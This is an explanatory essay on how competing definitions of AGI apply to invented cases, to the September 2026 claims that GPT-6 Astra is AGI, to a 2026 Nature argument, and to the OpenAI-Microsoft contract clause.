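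Disagreement over definitions is weaker evidence that AGI is near. Psychologists disagreed about the definition of intelligence in 1986, when no machine was anywhere close to it, so disagreement alone doesn't show how close AGI is. The friends in the holiday analogy also know that every theatre on their list is in the same city. Definitions of AGI may differ more, since a system could do most paid work without learning anything new, or learn superbly while knowing almost nothing. The analogy fits disputes over which tasks to count, or whether to require the median or the 90th percentile, better than it fits the dispute between capability and adaptation, in which the two sides may have had different goals from the start.

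## Whether AGI has arrived, definition by definition

People who define AGI differently can still agree on whether a particular machine qualifies. Four cases show where the main definitions lead to the same verdict and where they differ. The cases are invented to avoid disputes over what real products can do.

### Four invented cases

Suppose a company builds an AI that does nearly every job of 2026 better than the best professionals because its builders prepared it for whatever those jobs involve, but it never learns. If the tax rules change in April, it keeps filing returns under the old ones. Under OpenAI's Charter, it is AGI if it works unsupervised, and it remains AGI until enough jobs have changed. Hendrycks and colleagues would give it at most 89% because it would lose the points for learning. Anyone running Legg's search for weak points would soon find one by trying to teach it a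 new card game. It would also score low on Legg and Hutter's measure because it fails in any environment its builders didn't foresee, however simple. It would score near zero on Chollet's formula because its builders supplied the whole solution, and Wang wouldn't call it intelligent.

Suppose a quick learner starts with basic English and few other skills. Given the same lessons as a human trainee, it reaches the standard of a good professional in any job in half the time the trainee would need. On its first day it can't do most jobs and knows very little, so it doesn't meet the Charter's definition and gets a low AGI Score. Wang would already call it intelligent, and it meets ARC Prize's definition, because it learns at least as efficiently as people do. Bennett would also want to know whether it can plan its own experiments or only learns what a teacher sets. It isn't superhuman adaptable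 intelligence (SAI), because its learning stops at the level of a good professional.

After enough lessons, the learner could do nearly every job. If its owner then switched off its ability to learn, it would at first do those jobs exactly as well as before. Its status under a definition based on paid work would not change, but Wang would no longer call it intelligent.

Eight agents may be able to do research only as a team. One reads papers, another proposes hypotheses, another runs the robots, and all of them share a log of results. Bennett judges the whole system, so the team could be an artificial scientist if it can move between fields and humans do none of the thinking. The team also fits Wang's definition as long as the log changes what the agents do next. Chollet would count the division of labour as built-in knowledge, because the designers chose it. Research is a small part of the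 economy, so the team would have to do much more than research to meet the Charter's standard.

A robot with a crow's abilities would be far below AGI on every definition that compares machines with people, because it couldn't read, keep accounts or learn French. But if food were floating out of reach in a tube of water, the robot could, after a few failed attempts, drop in stones until the water rose. Wang would call this intelligence, because the robot acts in real time with a small memory, in situations nobody prepared it for, and changes its behaviour after failing.

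| Definition | Unchanging expert | Quick learner, first day | Research team as a whole | Robot crow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Charter | AGI | Not AGI | Not AGI | Not AGI |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | At most 89% | Low score | Depends on its other abilities | Close to 0% |
| Legg and Hutter | Low score | High score | Depends on how it does outside research | Some score |
| Wang | Not intelligent | Intelligent | Intelligent, if it learns from results | Intelligent |
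| ARC Prize | Not AGI | AGI | AGI only if it can learn any human skill | Not AGI |
| Bennett | Not AGI | AGI, if it can plan experiments | AGI, if it adapts as widely as a scientist | Not AGI |

Under Bennett's ordering, the robot crow is neither more nor less adaptable than a language model, because each completes tasks that the other can't. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran made a similar point in a comment on Daily Nous. He thinks that people are clearly more general than thermostats and calculators, but that some animals and artificial systems have an intelligence too different from ours for either to count as "more general".

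### The claims of September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, closed the press briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era". Brockman said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, and left users to decide whether Astra qualified. Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* quotes a report that Brockman, asked whether this was a formal declaration, described AGI as a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Three days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived".

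Neither of them gave a test, though Brockman had praised Turing for replacing an undefined word with something people could check in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch. The Next Web (2026) set his claim beside OpenAI's description of AGI as systems "generally smarter than humans", but that description doesn't specify which humans or at which tasks.

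Huang had offered standards before. Wu Jiangfeng (2026) recalls in Huxiu's *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* that in 2024 Huang spoke of a machine that could pass almost any exam written for people. By March 2026 he was saying that AGI already existed, meaning an agent that could create a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. R&D World notes that he put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at 0%. His September post mentioned neither standard. For *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, Roytburg (2026) asked the technology analyst Gil Luria whether Astra could build a billion-dollar company, and Luria called it "a hypothetical" until someone sees it happen. The claim was therefore unproven by Huang's March definition.

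A week after the launch, the AGI Society compared Astra with tests that researchers had proposed. They include the Coffee Test, in which a machine has to make coffee in a stranger's kitchen, and the Employment Test, in which it does ordinary paid jobs. The society found that no test for AGI was generally accepted and that nobody had directly evaluated Astra on several of the proposed dimensions. For the Turing test, and for the Lovelace Test, in which a system has to create something its designers can't account for, the society could cite only results from earlier GPT models. A newer model would probably do at least as well, but that is an inference.

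OpenAI reports uneven scores for Astra. The AGI Society lists 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics test, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use. Astra scored 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a set of complex professional tasks, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which Wu describes as closer to real office work. Wu concludes that Astra excels where the rules are clear and the answers checkable, and often fails when a process is long and its goal vague. That is a reasonable reading, but the scores need human results for comparison, because 41.4% on AutomationBench would be close to human performance if office workers scored 45% and far below it if they scored 95%.

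### Ten tasks from a bet

The AGI Society also included ten tasks that Marcus had cited in his reply to Huang. The tasks come from *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* (Marcus and Brundage, 2024), a bet between Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher. Marcus explains that the two men left out physical tasks, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, so that the bet would not depend on progress in robotics.

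Four of the ten tasks are ones we might expect an ordinary adult to manage, such as following the plot of a new film or learning a new video game within hours. Writing legal briefs without inventing cases and producing more than 10,000 lines of code without bugs both take expertise. The other four are at the limit of human ability: writing Pulitzer-calibre books and Oscar-calibre screenplays, making Nobel-calibre discoveries, and converting arbitrary published proofs into a form that a computer can verify.

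Marcus and Brundage treat success at eight of the ten tasks as strong evidence of generality. A system that managed all six easier tasks would still need two of the four hardest, so almost no human would pass. Forrester complains in *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* that Marcus helped write the definition based on ten human abilities, then shifted to tasks that look more like tests of superintelligence. The complaint about difficulty is fair, but the bet dates from December 2024, ten months before that definition, so Marcus didn't invent the tasks to exclude Astra.

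*2025 in AI predictions* judged that AI could perhaps do the reading task by the end of 2025, but not as many as four of the ten tasks. Progress since then has been greatest on the proofs. Models now produce long arguments that proof checkers accept, but the task specifies "arbitrary" proofs, so a judge may pick any proof in the literature. Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Roytburg that by the standard of the ten tasks "we just absolutely have not achieved AGI". Halperin tried a simpler task himself, asking GPT-5.6, an older model, to move his iTunes playlists to Spotify. It succeeded after he supervised it for three hours.

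Halperin also proposes looking for signs of AGI in real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates. Each extra percentage point of growth should raise real rates by roughly one point, so investors who expected AI to bring 10% growth would push them to around 10%. Rates have risen by three or four points since 2021, partly because of spending on data centres, and Astra's release added little. Real rates are useful evidence of what investors expect AI to do to the economy, but much weaker evidence of generality, because a perfectly general machine that cost more than the workers it could replace would hardly affect growth.

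### What other researchers said

Forrester quotes Marcus accusing Huang of trying to settle a scientific question "by corporate fiat". Mike Knoop of the ARC Prize Foundation wrote that the evidence wasn't there yet, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026).

In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales was confident that people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. This is an informal version of Legg's search for failures. Such a task would show that Astra lacks some human ability, but it might not matter under the Charter, because the task could have no economic value.

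Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that she doesn't believe Astra is AGI, because there is no stable definition to judge it by. Her premise supports only the weaker conclusion that we can't say in general whether Astra is AGI. We can still apply each definition separately. An argument in Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026) takes the disagreement as proof that AGI hasn't arrived, since crossing the threshold would have ended the dispute. This would be convincing if everyone had the same threshold in mind, but people with different thresholds would still disagree about the unchanging expert, however long they studied it.

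Blaise Agüera y Arcas holds that AGI arrived years ago. His 2023 Noema essay with Peter Norvig, *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, compares language models with ENIAC, the 1945 machine that people now recognise as the first general-purpose electronic computer, even though later ones are far faster. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, he tells Musser that generality and level of intelligence are separate dimensions. In his view, predicting text requires so much knowledge of the world that a system that masters language gains an open-ended range of abilities. A person who loses language after a brain injury, by contrast, may still play chess or do mathematics.

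Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, objects in the same article that a truly intelligent system wouldn't need to read the entire internet. He says it would be more compact than a person and learn better from less reading. Many people would fail that standard too. Bach is judging how a system acquired its abilities, while Agüera y Arcas is judging their range. Goertzel, who had been using Astra, told Musser that it only did things he could do himself, but faster, and that it lacked a creative spark.

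### The argument in *Nature*

Seven months before Astra, in February 2026, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks had argued in the journal *Nature* that language models already had general intelligence. Erika Johnson, in an article for the University of California San Diego, and Daily Nous set out their case, which comes to five premises:

1. A system has general intelligence if it can do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can, competently and across many fields. It needn't be perfect, know everything, work like a brain or surpass people.
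2. Individual people have general intelligence.
3. We infer other people's intelligence from what they say and do, without looking inside their heads, and should treat machines in the same way.
4. Current models hold convincing conversations, win gold medals in olympiads and solve PhD-level problems in several fields. They haven't made revolutionary discoveries, but hardly anyone has.
5. The ways in which models differ from people, such as having no body and no goals of their own, don't rule out general intelligence.

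If all five are true, current models have general intelligence. Whether the first two are compatible depends on what "a human" means. If it means "some human somewhere", people would lack general intelligence too, because no individual can do almost all the tasks that at least one human can do. The argument works better if it means a typical person, and its conclusion is then close to Legg's minimal AGI.

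Daniel Story, commenting on Daily Nous, found another tension. The four define general intelligence by human tasks, many of which involve a body, yet they call it "anthropocentric bias" to require one. They could avoid this by excluding physical tasks, as Morris and colleagues do. They could then say a body isn't required because physical tasks aren't cognitive, without alleging bias.

The philosopher Tim Maudlin objects to inferring intelligence from behaviour. A large enough look-up table could give a sensible reply to anything typed on a keyboard, but nobody would call it intelligent. He adds that where behaviour comes from is legitimate evidence. We can usually tell at a glance that the fruit in a shop grew on a tree, but a glance would not be enough if we knew that people had spent years making convincing imitations.

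The look-up table refutes the first premise as a strict definition. It is a weaker objection to the third, which treats behaviour only as evidence, and the fruit example works better there. But Cameron Buckner, another commenter, points out that researchers now intervene on a model's internal activity and can sometimes identify a process that deserves to be called an algorithm. Such evidence could answer Maudlin without defining intelligence purely by output.

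Some of the evidence for the fourth premise is weaker than it appears. Erika Johnson cites a 2025 experiment in which judges identified GPT-4.5 as human 73% of the time, much more often than they identified the actual humans as human. If a machine seems more human than people do, the judges must be relying partly on style. The expert problems are better evidence, and the mathematical results of late 2026 have made that evidence much stronger.

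The fifth premise is the hardest to accept without already holding a capability-based definition. On goals, the four compare a model to the Oracle of Delphi, which would count as intelligent even if it spoke only when asked a question. Will Conner replies on Daily Nous that general intelligence may require forming new goals in unfamiliar situations and pursuing them adaptively, and that the comparison doesn't show otherwise. Bennett's artificial scientist would need that ability.

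The four say that a chess master who took ten years to reach a given standard is as good a player as one who took a single year. They are equally good at chess, but Chollet would reply that the faster learner is more intelligent. Elisa Freschi adds that the difference in the amount of experience between a child and a model is far larger than ten to one. The example therefore restates the disagreement between capability and adaptation and gives neither side a reason to change its view.

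*Turing cycles* (2026) objects that the essay slips from "general intelligence" to "AGI". A reader who accepts that models are general in the way an ordinary person is may then assume that they can do most paid work, which is what AGI means in OpenAI's Charter. The essay makes a good case for that kind of generality, but gives little support to the claim that models can do most paid work.

### What the newest models have shown

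The table applies each definition to the strongest evidence available by early December 2026. "Untested" means nobody has published a result that would show whether the definition has been met.

| Definition | What it measures | Evidence for the newest models | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig | Range of tasks, at any level | Models attempt nearly anything in text | Met |
| Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks | Breadth and depth of an individual person | Conversation, exams and expert problems | Met, if behaviour is enough |
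| OpenAI's Charter | Autonomous work better than people's, across most of the economy | Astra fails many office and professional tasks | Unmet |
| Morris and colleagues, "Competent AGI" | Level of the median skilled adult in most cognitive tasks | Very strong in mathematics and coding, but no complete benchmark exists | Untested |
| Legg, minimal AGI | Typical human tasks, then months of searching for failures | No published search | Untested |
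| Hendrycks and colleagues | Ten abilities from human intelligence tests | 57% for GPT-5 in 2025 | Unmet by GPT-5, untested since |
| Burnell and colleagues | Percentile among adults in ten faculties | Many tests were still missing in March | No threshold set |
| Legg and Hutter | Reward across all computable environments | Nobody can calculate the score | No threshold set |
| Wang | Adaptation with too little knowledge and too few resources | Learning within a session, and for longer with notes | Met for short periods, untested over months |
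| ARC Prize | Learning any human skill as efficiently as people do | Fewer moves than people in unfamiliar games | Met for those games, otherwise untested |
| Goldfeder and colleagues, SAI | Speed of learning to outperform people at any task | No test across a wide range of new tasks | Untested |
| Bennett | Adapting as generally as a human scientist | New results in mathematics and biology, on questions people chose | Untested |

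The Charter's row is open to dispute because no one has run a trial across most occupations, but the available evidence suggests that its definition has not been met. Huxiu reports that Astra, working alone, has a 50% success rate on tasks of about 12 hours, and reaches 80% only on tasks of about 70 minutes. An employer would have to check every long piece of work or hand over only short ones, and neither fits "highly autonomous". The same article describes an AI that ran a shop in San Francisco. It fell behind on the rent, approved staff leave too readily and lost $62,000 in four months. One shop proves little, since plenty of human owners lose money in their first months, but missing the rent is an elementary mistake.

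Several of the untested standards would not be hard to test. Hendrycks and colleagues have published their sample tasks, and a small team could probably grade GPT-6.2 or Claude Fable 5.2 on them in a few weeks. But testing a model against Bennett's or Wang's definition would take months of observation, and a company may replace the model before the test is finished.

### A model, its harness or a whole company

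Several cells in the table also depend on what the tester counts as the system. Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3, 62.7% and 99.9%, came from the same model in two harnesses. Wu considers the lower score closer to the model's own ability and the higher one the result of a complete system. Wu doesn't regard the higher score as cheating, because in actual use AI always runs with memory and tools. For someone deciding whether to employ Astra, the complete system is the right thing to judge.

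Comparing that system with people takes more care. ARC Prize warned that when Astra could write and run its own code, the result reflected the combined performance of the model and its tools. The human players had no code interpreter or scratch pad. A fair test could give people the same tools or remove the model's. Either way, the tester should choose the harness before seeing the tasks and use it for all of them. Otherwise, someone could use one harness for law and another for games, then credit the model with a range that no single setup had.

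People can make the same mistake with a company's whole list of models. Suppose a company has three models and a test has 100 tasks. Model X passes tasks 1 to 60, Y passes 41 to 90, and Z passes 81 to 100. Together they pass all 100 tasks, although none passes more than 60 alone. If employees choose the model for each task, some of the generality comes from the employees. If a program chooses correctly nine times out of ten, the program and the three models together are one system that deserves credit for the tasks it passes, which should average at least 90.

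In September, within days of the claims about Astra, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The AGI Society points out that, by OpenAI's account, a more capable internal model produced the proof and the company then used Astra to formalise and verify it. If the proof is correct, it is strong evidence of what OpenAI's models can do together, but weaker evidence about Astra, the model Huang congratulated OpenAI on.

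### When AGI was a term in a contract

For several years, a lot of money depended on the definition of AGI. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, traces the clause to 2019, when Microsoft invested in OpenAI and OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies". Microsoft's rights would end once AGI existed, so the two companies needed a more precise definition than the Charter's. Their 2023 agreement included a profit test of $100 billion, which, according to press reports that Willison cites, was roughly the maximum that OpenAI owed its earliest investors. The test in effect set the arrival of AGI at the point when those investors could be sure of their return.

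Until October 2025, OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, and Fortune (2025) reports that Microsoft worried that OpenAI would declare it too early. The companies then agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any such claim (OpenAI, 2025). They changed the terms again six months later (OpenAI, 2026).

| | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Through 2032, exclusive until AGI | Through 2032, not exclusive |
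| OpenAI's revenue payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, up to a fixed total |
| Where OpenAI can sell access to its models | Mainly Microsoft's cloud, until AGI | Any company's cloud |

The April announcement mentions neither AGI nor the panel. It says OpenAI's payments will continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", which Willison and the analyst firm Directions on Microsoft (2026) read as the end of the AGI clause. Brockman confirmed at the Astra briefing that the term AGI no longer triggered anything in the contract.

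The timing affects how much weight to give Brockman's remark. Under the October terms, a formal declaration by OpenAI would have sent the question to the panel, and if the panel had agreed, the payments to Microsoft would have ended. Microsoft would therefore have had a strong reason to demand evidence. By September 2026, when OpenAI's president welcomed reporters to the AGI era, such a claim had no effect on payments between the companies, and nobody was required to verify it.

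### Definitions and business plans

Wu argues that each company's definition suits what it sells. OpenAI defines AGI by paid work and builds agents that write software and operate computers. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, finds the term AGI too vague and prefers "powerful AI", meaning systems that match top experts in most important fields, work alone for days or weeks and run as millions of copies. That description emphasises speed and scale, and with them the danger of misuse or loss of control, which Anthropic presents as its particular concern. Google DeepMind has published grids and cognitive profiles and paid for a competition to fill the gaps in its tests, which fits a company with a large research laboratory.

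Companies' definitions of AGI do fit their products, but that doesn't show which came first. A company may choose a definition that makes its products look good, or it may build those products because its founders already thought of intelligence that way. OpenAI wrote its Charter in 2018, more than four years before ChatGPT, so it can't have chosen the Charter's definition to suit a product it was already selling.

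Nvidia has a more direct interest. The Next Web reports that Nvidia invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February 2026 and that Huang's post promised 400,000 more of its chips. If 100,000 chips had produced AGI, customers would have a good reason to order more. The claim could still be true, since Nvidia's interest doesn't change what Astra can do. But Huang's earlier standards for AGI, exam performance and a billion-dollar app, could be tested, while this time he gave no standard, so nobody can check whether he is wrong.
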